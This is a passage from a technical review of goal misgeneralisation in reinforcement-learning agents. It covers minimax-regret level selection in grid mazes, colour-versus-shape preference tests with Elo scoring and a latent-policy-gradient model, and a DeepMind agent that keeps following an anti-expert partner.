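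Internal evidence can also suggest which new layouts to test. An experimenter who knows that the Sokoban agent favours whichever route connects first can design a level in which it will take the longer route. Thousands of solved puzzles might not reveal this preference, because both routes lead to the same final state.

But finding internal evidence depends on knowing what to look for. Mini and colleagues looked for channels that followed the cheese, and Bush and colleagues trained their probes to predict moves they had already defined. The channels in both games also line up with the squares of the board, which makes a position or a route unusually easy to recognise. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit did, so the 11 relevant channels that Mini and colleagues found do not fully explain its attraction to the cheese.

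## Training on the mazes where the agent does worst

An obvious remedy for a mouse that heads for the corner instead of the cheese is to add training mazes with the cheese somewhere else, but a designer who doesn't know about the problem has no reason to add them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues looked for a way to train on such mazes without knowing in advance what the mouse would pursue instead of the cheese. A mouse that ignores the cheese does much worse in those mazes than it could have done, so a program that searches for mazes with a large shortfall should find them.

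### Measuring the shortfall

Decision theorists call this shortfall regret. If V(π; θ) is the average reward that policy π earns in level θ, its regret there is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

If the reward for cheese is 1, a mouse that could easily have reached the cheese but never does has a regret of about 1. If walls cut the cheese off, the regret is 0, because no policy could have done better.

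The researchers chose mazes by regret rather than low reward because some mazes are impossible to solve. When they had a program pick the mazes where the mouse earned least, in most runs about 80% of its picks were impossible. The agents learned so little that they failed even in ordinary mazes.

The researchers also define a distinguishing level exactly. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, so training there never discourages the proxy. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than some constant C. The definition requires only one such policy because walls may block the corner, in which case every policy does equally well on the proxy, including one that goes to the cheese. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment,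 and goal misgeneralisation is most worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Two theorems

Training rarely finds the best policy, so both theorems allow for a tolerance ε. The theorems concern two aims of training. The usual aim is to maximise average reward over a fixed mix of levels. The alternative, minimax regret, is to minimise the policy's greatest regret in any level.

The first theorem says that approximately maximising average reward permits goal misgeneralisation when distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and V with the subscript "train" or "deploy" is the average reward over those levels. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and satisfies

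$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_{\text{train}}(\pi') - \varepsilon, \qquad V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) < \max_{\pi'} V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi') - \beta C.$$

The proof uses a policy that is best for the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

The second theorem says that approximately minimising the greatest regret rules this out. If

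$$\max_{\theta} G(\pi;\theta) \le \min_{\pi'}\max_{\theta} G(\pi';\theta) + \varepsilon, \quad\text{then}\quad V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi') - \varepsilon$$

for any mix of levels in deployment. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level. Some policy then plays every level as well as possible and has no regret anywhere, so the minimum on the left is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mix of them.

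Suppose 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner (α = 0.01), and we ignore the small penalty for delay. A mouse that always goes to the corner, and never touches the cheese by accident elsewhere, earns 0.99 in training, which is good enough if the tolerance is 0.01. If every deployed level is distinguishing, the same mouse earns 0. An adversary (a program that chooses levels to maximise the mouse's regret) would pick a maze with the cheese moved, where the regret is 1.

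| Policy | Average reward in training | Average reward in deployment | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, but fails 2% of the time in any maze | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Always reaches the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A slightly clumsy mouse with the intended goal therefore earns less average reward in training than a skilful mouse with the wrong goal, but its greatest regret across the mazes is much lower.

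The first theorem shows only that a bad policy is among the acceptable ones. Whether training finds that policy depends on the biases of the learning method, which the theorem leaves out. The second theorem almost restates its premise, since a policy that does nearly as well as possible in every level must also do so in the levels where it is deployed. It rules out incompetent policies as well as those with wrong goals. The hard part is getting a real training procedure to produce a policy that does this well in every level.

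### Choosing the levels

The researchers tested this in three worlds, each a 13 by 13 grid with walls on about a quarter of the squares:

- In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary levels have the cheese in the top-left corner, and distinguishing levels have it anywhere.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, which can be anywhere. Distinguishing levels place the two separately, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either one.
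- In Keys and Chests, a small version of the earlier game, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The researchers trained agents with PPO in three ways. Domain randomisation, the standard method, draws every batch of levels from a fixed mix. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in that mix from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100% for comparison.

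Prioritised level replay (PLR) draws levels from the same mix but keeps a store of 4,096. It estimates the agent's regret in each new level, keeps the levels with the highest estimates, and trains the agent only on levels from the store. When distinguishing levels make up 0.1% of the mix, one turns up about once in every four batches of 256. PLR can then reuse that level for as long as the agent does badly in it.

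ACCEL works the same way but also adds altered copies of the levels it has just used for training. An edit might move a wall or the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so they could produce new distinguishing levels only from those ACCEL had already found.

Both methods need the highest possible reward in a level to estimate regret. The researchers tried two estimators. The first subtracts the agent's current average reward from the highest reward it has ever earned in the level. The second instead uses the true maximum, which a separate program computes by solving the level. For Keys and Chests, that program checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting things. Few real tasks have such a solver, but the researchers included it to imitate better estimators than those now available.

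The estimator that needs less compute works only in levels where the agent sometimes succeeds by luck. If a mouse reaches the cheese in one attempt out of 20, its best reward is 1 and its average is 0.05, so the estimator correctly gives a regret of 0.95. If the mouse has never reached the cheese, both rewards and the estimate are 0, although the true regret is 1.

### How many distinguishing levels each method needs

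Under domain randomisation, agents pursued the proxy in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. An agent in Cheese in the Corner trained on roughly 1.5 million mazes, so at a share of 1% it still misgeneralised after training on about 15,000 mazes with the cheese moved.

To check that these were goal failures, the researchers also scored the agents on the proxies, by counting visits to the corner or the dish and the keys the mouse was carrying. The agents scored high on the proxies where their true scores were low, and they did well in ordinary levels.

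Choosing levels by regret helped in all three worlds. In Cheese in the Corner, PLR and ACCEL both prevented misgeneralisation with either estimator at a 1% share of distinguishing levels, and some combinations did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact maximum did best, succeeding in every world at every share above zero, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

The other combinations all failed when the share of distinguishing levels was too low, although the second theorem holds for any share. The theorem assumes an adversary that can choose any level, whereas PLR can only choose from levels it has drawn. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even with no distinguishing levels in the mix, but the edits themselves supplied the missing levels.

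In Keys and Chests, the estimator that uses the agent's best past reward underestimates regret in levels with only three chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, but it is much less likely to do so by luck when there are only three to find, so its best past reward and estimated regret are both low. ACCEL with this estimator did worse than domain randomisation, apparently because its edits produced more of the levels that the estimator had wrongly ranked highly.

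Better estimates of regret may help. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also find that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels. They propose a new estimate that outperforms existing ones in their experiments. Keys and Chests would be a good test of whether it also helps with wrong goals.

### A map of 122 cheese positions

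The researchers tested where the cheese has to be for the mouse to find it, which an average score does not show. In one maze, they kept the layout and the mouse's starting square fixed and placed the cheese on each of the 122 other open squares in turn, colouring each square by the average reward the mouse earned with the cheese there.

The mouse's start-state robustness is the fraction of 122 starts, differing only in the position of the cheese, from which it succeeds. This fraction generally grew with the share of distinguishing levels and with more advanced training methods. Some agents also had blind spots, which are cheese positions where they did badly despite succeeding at others. The map does not show whether the mouse went to the corner or got stuck in these cases, so it is most informative alongside the proxy scores.

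Each map covers one maze and one training run. It complements the map by Mini and colleagues, which kept the cheese still and varied the mouse's position. An experimenter could vary both. This maze has 123 open squares, which gives 15,006 pairs of positions for the mouse and the cheese. Testing them all at the researchers' 512 steps per level would take under 8 million steps, compared with 200 million for training the agent.

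### Why 2% was enough in CoinRun

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation, but two of the grid worlds needed about 10%. Langosco and colleagues tried no share between zero and 2%, so a smaller one might also have worked.

The threshold also depends on how the agent receives information. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately gave the network the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When they gave each position once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. CoinRun agents see an image instead, so the artwork determines how prominent the coin and the wall are.

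Longer training lowers the threshold somewhat. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with domain randomisation at a share of 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. At lower shares, agents trained this way for 1.5 billion steps were still less robust than agents trained with most of the adversarial methods for 200 million. But training time probably doesn't explain the difference between CoinRun and Cheese in the Corner, since agents in both trained for 200 million steps.

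Accidental success may be part of the explanation. A CoinRun agent earns the reward whenever it touches a misplaced coin by accident during training, so it has many chances to learn that a coin in the middle of a level is valuable. A mouse on its way to the corner is less likely to cross the one square with the cheese. Langosco and colleagues also found that even agents trained without misplaced coins missed fewer coins than they would have if the coin had been invisible, so the extra levels may have strengthened a weak tendency to go for the coin that already existed. No experiment has separated these explanations.

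### When the assumptions fail

The level generator must be able to produce a distinguishing level, though the designer does not need to recognise it or know the proxy. In Cheese in the Corner, someone had to make the position of the cheese a variable. If the colour of the cheese never varied, the second theorem would give no guarantee about a maze with cheese of another colour.

The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels. Suppose the program that gives the reward checks whether the mouse is in the corner instead of whether it has reached the cheese, because the cheese was in the corner in every level the designer looked at. A mouse that goes to the cheese would then have high regret whenever the cheese was elsewhere. The adversary would select those mazes, and training would teach the mouse to ignore the cheese. Under domain randomisation, the mistake would affect 1% of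 training levels if α were 0.01, but under an adversary it could affect most of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect their approach to improve as AI becomes more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding rare levels. Such an adversary would be equally good at finding levels where the reward is wrong, and would train the agent on them.

The proof of the second theorem also requires the agent to see the whole level. Suppose cheese lies behind one of two identical doors, and opening the wrong one ends the episode. No mouse can do better than guess, which gives a regret of 0.5. An adversary could present this level indefinitely, and the mouse would have no incentive to correct a habit that gave it a regret of 0.4 on other levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem, in which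 the adversary chooses only levels where regret cannot fall further. One fix is to choose, among policies with the same maximum regret, those with less regret on the remaining levels.

An agent with a guarantee of low regret may still do harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a shortfall from the best possible result does not distinguish a disappointing outcome from a harmful one. They propose comparing the agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. If the best possible score is 1 and the world would have scored 0.95 without the agent, an agent with a regret of 0.1 would score 0.9 and make things worse. This problem does not arise in the grid worlds, where the worst outcome is that the mouse does not get the cheese.

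### Asking an expert

If the designer cannot generate distinguishing levels before deployment, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and another, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. In 1,000 test levels, the first agent could ask the expert to choose its next move.

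In one set of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure, for example when even its most likely move had a low probability. This always did better than no help, but the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then had the agent ask when a program detected unusual inputs, using either the game image or the network's internal activations. This did better, especially with the activations. But asking at random moments did about as well as using the detector and significantly better than asking when unsure, probably because it spread the requests over the whole level.

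To see how much better the timing could be, they trained two more programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. Both did far better than asking at random. The program given the game image asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the ordinary agent's activations asked 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one. It tended to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

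Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations do not represent the coin. If so, no method that relies on those activations could detect that the coin had moved. This fits the critic's lack of response to the coin, but it is hard to reconcile with Langosco and colleagues' finding that their agents did slightly better with a visible coin than with an invisible one. Alternatively, the activations may have contained information about the coin that the program ignored when it learned to ask for help near ledges. Training a probe to predict the coin's position from the activations would test the claim more directly. The maze mouse that Mini and colleagues studied did track the cheese, but the cheese's position had varied within a small region during training, so tracking it was useful.

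Asking for help removes the need for distinguishing levels in training, but it requires an expert who knows the intended goal and is available during deployment. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for this problem in a variety of environments. The agent trains without access to an expert, then must decide when to act alone and when to hand over control.

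## Agents made to choose between two objects

Moving the cheese or the coin separates the goal object from its usual place, but it does not show how the agent recognises the object. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the reward is always a yellow diagonal line in a random place. It could be looking for anything yellow or for any line, and both rules lead it to the same square. An experimenter can tell these rules apart by replacing the yellow line with two objects that each keep one of its features, such as a yellow gem and a red line.

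When Langosco and colleagues ran this test, the mouse went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 runs. This is goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted the mouse to collect lines rather than yellow things.

The 89% figure excludes runs in which the mouse had to cross the red line to reach the gem. A fair count should also exclude mazes where the gem lies on the only route to the line, because a mouse heading for the line would touch the gem first and appear to have chosen it.

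Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a bigger problem in how the game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The mouse therefore probably could not see the red line in roughly half of the original runs. The mouse still seems to prefer the gem. Even if it took the gem every time the line was invisible, it would have had to take the gem in 78% of the other runs to reach 89% overall.

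### Retraining the same agent 100 times

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the test. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares and had no dead ends, so the mouse could always reach either object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours that stayed visible after shrinking. Training one agent took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could repeat it many times.

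They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. They then tested each agent in the same 1,000 new levels and measured two things:

- Preference is the share of runs in which the agent reaches a given object first. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time by accident, so they treated 80% as a full preference.
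- Capability is the average number of steps the agent takes to reach either object. A trained agent takes about 4 steps and an agent that moves at random takes about 96.

Measuring both separates goal failures from capability failures. An average can mislead, because an agent that is quick in most levels but stuck in the rest will look slow in all of them. This was rarely observed.

When the agents chose between a yellow gem and a red line, most were capable and strongly preferred the gem. Several were equally capable but had no preference. When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same 100 agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. For example, agents 3016 and 3472 were both fully capable, but 3016 chose the green line and 3472 chose the yellow gem. With a blue line, the agents went back to preferring the gem, and some became much slower.

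### What the agent sees in each colour channel

A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together. In later experiments, Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the background black, so each object appeared only in the channels that make up its colour.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (in training) | line | line | nothing |
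| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |

During training, an agent can find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. Suppose it relies on green alone. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it sees only the gem and goes there, which looks like a preference for colour. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, it sees two equally bright objects that differ only in shape. If it goes to the line, it appears to prefer shape, although it is still using only the green channel.

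Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation by making agents choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, which is a strong relationship but leaves a lot unexplained. For example, Agent 8894 preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well.

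Another experiment fits less well. The researchers trained 100 agents on a red line against black, which leaves only one useful channel, and expected no misgeneralisation. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the gem. The researchers could not explain this, though they noticed that some of these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they mistook the lines for walls. If so, the green in the yellow line might have led some agents to avoid it.

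### One agent in 500

They also trained 512 agents on a white line, which appears in all three colour channels and so can be learned in more ways. Only one agent, number 439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another agent did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

Among this many agents, some will show odd preferences by chance. One agent preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but only by a few points, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss this as a statistical artefact. Chance is an unlikely explanation for Agent 439's result, because it moves a result over 1,000 levels by only about three percentage points either way. A developer who trained a single agent and tested it only on white lines could not tell which of the 512 it resembled.

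Image classifiers also vary in this way. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed classifiers a new object and tested whether they matched it to an object of the same shape or one of the same colour. The strength of the preference for shape varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed, even though they classified ordinary photographs about equally well.

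### Scoring 24 objects on one scale

A choice between one gem and one line is weak evidence about colour and shape in general. In May 2026, Brown and Young published a much larger version of the test, with 298 agents trained by PPO in random 8 by 8 mazes. Each agent learned to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. Many then had a second stage of training with another object, and some trained with a distractor object in the maze.

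The training objects were black, red or blue, and shaped like a cross, a plus sign, a diamond or a ring. For the tests, Brown and Young added one colour, green, and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This gives 24 combinations of colour and shape, and 276 possible pairs. They ran every agent on every pair for 100 episodes, for a total of more than eight million episodes.

They summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the predicted probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

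$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

The agent chooses A 76% of the time when A leads by 200 points, and 91% of the time when it leads by 400. Sometimes an agent reaches neither object, so Brown and Young treated "no goal" as another competitor and set its score to zero. The agent usually ignores or fails to reach an object with a negative score. Most objects had negative scores, so the typical agent pursued only a few of the 24.

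Elo scores can describe an agent's preferences only if those preferences fit on a single scale. No set of scores could describe an agent that usually chose crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. To test this, Brown and Young calculated the scores from three-quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted the rest, repeating the process until every pair had been held out once. Excluding near-ties, where the agent's two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Most of these agents therefore behave as if they rank objects consistently, including objects they never encountered in training.

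### How earlier goals affect later ones

Some features influenced choices much more than others. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. On average, shape mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence, while black had little, probably because the maze walls are also black.

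Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first stage scored much higher than in comparable agents never trained on it. Testing with only the red cross would confirm that the second stage had worked but would not detect the older goal.

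Early goals could also prevent new ones from forming. When an agent had already trained on a red object of another shape, training it on a red cross mostly strengthened its preference for red. It valued crosses much less than did an agent trained on the red cross from the start. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food.

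The order of training can matter. When two goals share a feature, an agent trained on the cross second often values crosses much less than one trained on it first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young wanted to predict an agent's choices from a description of its training alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

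1. A list φ describes each object by its colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and a 0 for everything else.
2. A list w of ten numbers stands for what the agent has learned so far. The object's value to the agent is v = φ · Sw, where S is a table of numbers called the saliency matrix. S controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects another.
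3. The probability that the agent goes to the object, when it is alone in the maze, is Π = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ).
4. The simulation changes w in small steps to increase an objective J. When the training stage ends, the next one starts from the final w.
5. To predict a choice between two objects, the method gives each a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Reaching neither has a value of zero.

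The objective for a stage without a distractor is

$$J = \Pi + \tau\left[-\Pi\log\Pi - (1-\Pi)\log(1-\Pi)\right].$$

The first term rewards reaching the object. The term in brackets is the entropy, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to go or not, so it stops the value from rising forever. The two terms balance when v = 1/τ. Brown and Young fitted τ, S and the starting value of w to the agents' observed choices. These are 57 numbers in total, shared by all 298 agents. The fitted τ was about 0.7, which gives the simulated agent about an 81% chance of reaching its training object.

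A small example shows how the method produces blocking. Suppose τ = 0.5, so training stops when the object's value reaches 2. Every feature starts at zero, and training on one feature does not affect the others. The learning rates are 6 for cross, 3 for red and 1 for diamond. Each feature of the training object then gains value in proportion to its learning rate.

An agent trained on a red diamond assigns a value of 1.5 to red and 0.5 to diamond. If it then trains on a red cross, the cross's color already makes it worth 1.5. That is 0.5 short of the full 2, and cross gets two-thirds of the difference, or 0.33. An agent that starts with the red cross gives cross two-thirds of the full 2, or 1.33. The table also shows what each agent would do if it had to choose between a red ring and a blue cross.

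| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Goes to red ring | Goes to blue cross | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.67 | 0 | 1.33 | 29% | 56% | 15% |
| Red diamond | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 69% | 15% | 15% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

The last two agents trained on the same objects and value red equally, but the one that trained on the cross first is about twice as likely to choose the blue cross. The example also reproduces persistence, since diamond's value stays at 0.5 while the agent trains on the red cross because nothing in that stage changes it. Persistence is built into this simplified version, which has no way to forget, whereas Brown and Young observed it in real networks.

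### Predicting kinds of training it was not fitted to

Brown and Young scored the predictions by their divergence from the agents' observed choices, where 0 is a perfect match. They compared the method with a version that ignores the order of the stages, a version that considers only the last stage, and a guess that gives all three outcomes equal probability.

| What the predictions were fitted to and tested on | Full method | Order ignored | Last stage only | Equal guess |
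|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents, same agents | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.204 | 0.368 |
| Three-quarters of training sequences, the rest | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.207 | 0.368 |
| One-stage training, two-stage training | 0.185 | 0.202 | 0.264 | 0.378 |
| No distractors, with distractors | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.190 | 0.366 |

The third row is the hardest test, since the method had never been fitted to an agent with two goals. The method's error was still about half that of guessing. Considering only the last stage gave much larger errors in every row, which is further evidence that earlier goals persist. Ignoring the order increased the error only slightly, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents, though it can matter a lot in particular cases.

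When fitted to all agents, the method picked the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs with a clear preference. That figure fell to 79% when Brown and Young ignored episodes that reached neither object, possibly because more of the pairs that agents rarely pursued then counted as having a clear preference. Both figures come from the same agents used to fit the method. The method could also be improved, since scores fitted directly to each agent's choices had an error of only 0.092.

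Some of the remaining error may be due to chance, because Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had shown that the seed alone can change which object an agent prefers. Brown and Young argue that their many similar training sequences partly make up for this. That should work for averages, such as the strength of crosses, but it does not show how reliably the method could predict a particular agent if someone retrained it. They also used only one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze.

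### Why colour won in some studies and shape in others

Agents usually chose by colour in the yellow-line experiments, at least when the alternative was a red line, but tended to choose by shape in Brown and Young's mazes. Brown and Young suggest that their result reflects a general tendency to favour shape in convolutional networks, which process images by checking for the same small patterns at every position. Ritter and colleagues found that such networks, trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, matched objects by shape in 68% of cases on one set of images and 97% on another. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, found that even simple networks can develop a bias towards shape from a few categories and examples.

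But the agents that preferred yellow gems also had convolutional networks, so this type of network cannot be the whole explanation. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) found evidence in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* that the training data matter more. Their agent received a one-word instruction in a simulated room and had to bump into whichever of two objects matched it. Some words named colours and others named shapes. A few invented words were each paired with a single colour and shape, so "dax" might always go with a black pencil. The experimenters then told the agent to find a dax and offered it a blue pencil and a black fork.

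An agent that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words usually chose the object with the matching colour. Only an agent trained on 20 shape words and no colour words clearly preferred shape. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is easier to learn because it is directly present in the pixel values, whereas the network has to compute shape from them. They think Ritter and colleagues found a preference for shape because far more of ImageNet's categories depend on shape than on colour.

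This does not explain Brown and Young's result, since their agents had no category names to learn from. Their choice of shapes is a more likely explanation. In their fitted model, the learning rates were 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. If they had trained only on red and blue diamonds, they would probably have reported that colour outweighs shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used only lines and gems, and a diagonal line may be a weak shape cue, as the diamond was. Black objects also tilt Brown and Young's average towards shape, because black is a poor cue in a maze with black walls, but most of the shapes had higher learning rates than red and blue too.

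Object size may have mattered in the original yellow-line test, because a square in the largest mazes was only two or three pixels wide after shrinking, which left little shape to see. Small size cannot explain the later results. Agents still mostly chose the yellow gem over the red line in the simplified mazes, where a square was about 13 pixels wide, close to Brown and Young's 16.

Differences in the colours themselves are more promising. Yellow occupies both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to use only one and then fail to see a line of the other colour. Brown and Young's red, blue and green objects each use a single channel. The floor also matters, because red and blue objects never appear in the same channel on a black floor, but both would be dark patches in the green channel on a white one. An agent relying on that channel could then tell them apart only by shape.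 Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that changing the background from textures to black altered which agents preferred the line, so such an effect is plausible.

The networks also differed. Both yellow-line studies used a design called IMPALA, while Brown and Young used an older one developed for DQN. These experiments changed the background, seed, vocabulary or objects within one set-up, but none tested both networks on both sets of images. Testing all four combinations with 20 seeds each would require 80 agents. If each agent trained as quickly as those in the simplified mazes, one graphics processor could train them all in about 53 hours.

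## An agent that learned to follow its partner

The proxies so far have been places, directions and features of objects. A trained agent can also come to rely on another agent, whose behaviour may change from one episode to the next. Shah and colleagues, who ran the invisible-coin test in CoinRun, describe such a case in *Goal Misgeneralization*. It arose unintentionally from an earlier DeepMind project on agents that learn from others, as Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) explain in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*.

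### Spheres in a hidden order

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) describe that project in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. The agent moves around a simulated square field, 16 to 37 metres across, with bumpy ground, obstacles and several large coloured spheres. At the start of each game, the simulation picks a random circular order for the spheres and does not reveal it. The first sphere the agent enters always earns 1 point. After that, the agent earns 1 point for entering the next sphere in the order, in either direction, and loses 1 point for entering a wrong one, after which it carries on as if it had just begun. Five spheres allow 12 different orders, if an order and its reverse count as one, so a guess at the order is right one time in 12.

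The agent receives readings from 196 simulated laser beams. Each reading gives the type and distance of the object the beam hits, and the colour if the object is a sphere. The agent also receives its reward from the previous step and has a memory that lasts for the episode. A bot programmed with the order walks the same field. During training, the bot disappears and reappears at random, so the agent benefits from remembering the route.

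The agent learned to copy the bot through reinforcement learning, rather than through imitation learning from recorded demonstrations, as the robot policies did. It was trained on its own reward and was not told what the bot's actions were, but copying the bot was a good way to earn points. After training, the network no longer changes, and the agent picks up each new route within a single episode by watching the bot.

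### Replacing the expert with an anti-expert

To test the agent, Shah's team replaced the expert bot with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the worst possible order. They used games with five spheres and 100 random seeds. The agent did about as well as the expert when paired with one, but it kept following when paired with the anti-expert and did far worse than a random policy. Moving at random or standing still earns about 0 or 1 point.

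Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, E and back to A. An anti-expert can go A, C, E, B, D and back to A, which is wrong at every sphere after the first. The table gives the total after ten spheres for three ways of responding to a partner.

| Behaviour | Points after ten spheres |
|---|---|
| Follows an expert | 10 |
| Follows the anti-expert throughout | −8 |
| Follows the anti-expert until the third penalty, then visits the spheres in the correct order | 4 |

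The third row is possible because an agent can work out the order from three penalties. If it is penalised for going from A to C, C to E and E to B, then none of these pairs are neighbours. The neighbours of C must therefore be B and D, and those of E must be A and D. That leaves A and B next to each other, so only one order fits. An agent that knew the rules and used its reward could learn as much from the anti-expert as from the expert, but would lose three points doing so. The video page for *Goal Misgeneralization* says more generally that the agent receives its rewards as observations, so it could in principle realise that it was visiting the wrong spheres.

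A random policy is a weak baseline because it wanders and rarely enters a sphere. A stronger baseline would walk competently to spheres picked at random. At least one of the other four spheres is always a correct next step, so this policy would lose at most half a point per sphere on average, while the anti-expert's follower loses a whole point. The follower therefore does worse than an agent that simply doesn't know the order. Its losses also add up quickly, since an expert bot averaged 23.5 points in a typical five-sphere game on flat ground.

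The same agent can also fail through incompetence. When the researchers flipped its observations vertically, it got stuck. A stuck agent enters few spheres, so it probably scores near zero, well above its score when it skilfully follows the anti-expert. A tester who ranked the two failures by score would rank the stuck agent higher.

### The partner as part of the start state

A tester could put the agent, the spheres and the obstacles exactly where they were in a training game and still get either result, depending on which bot was present. The two situations may look identical at first. The start state therefore has to include the partner's program, just as a full description of the blind mouse had to include how many moves it had already made.

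The hidden order is also part of the start state, which allows a neater version of the test. The tester could keep the bot's route the same and change which order earns points, turning the bot into an anti-expert. As long as the agent followed the same route, its laser readings would be the same as before and only its rewards would differ. If it ignored the rewards, it would keep following that route and get the opposite score.

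Varying the field would not have revealed this. Bhoopchand and colleagues tested their best agent in fields rougher and more cluttered than those it trained in, with different numbers of spheres and with bots that moved at different speeds, and it coped with much of this variation. In another test, the bot demonstrated one of the two correct directions, and the agent followed the bot's direction in every loop it completed across 1,000 trials, which is strong evidence that it got its route from the bot. But as long as the bot is right, an agent whose goal is to visit the spheres in the correct order gets the same score as one that copies its partner.

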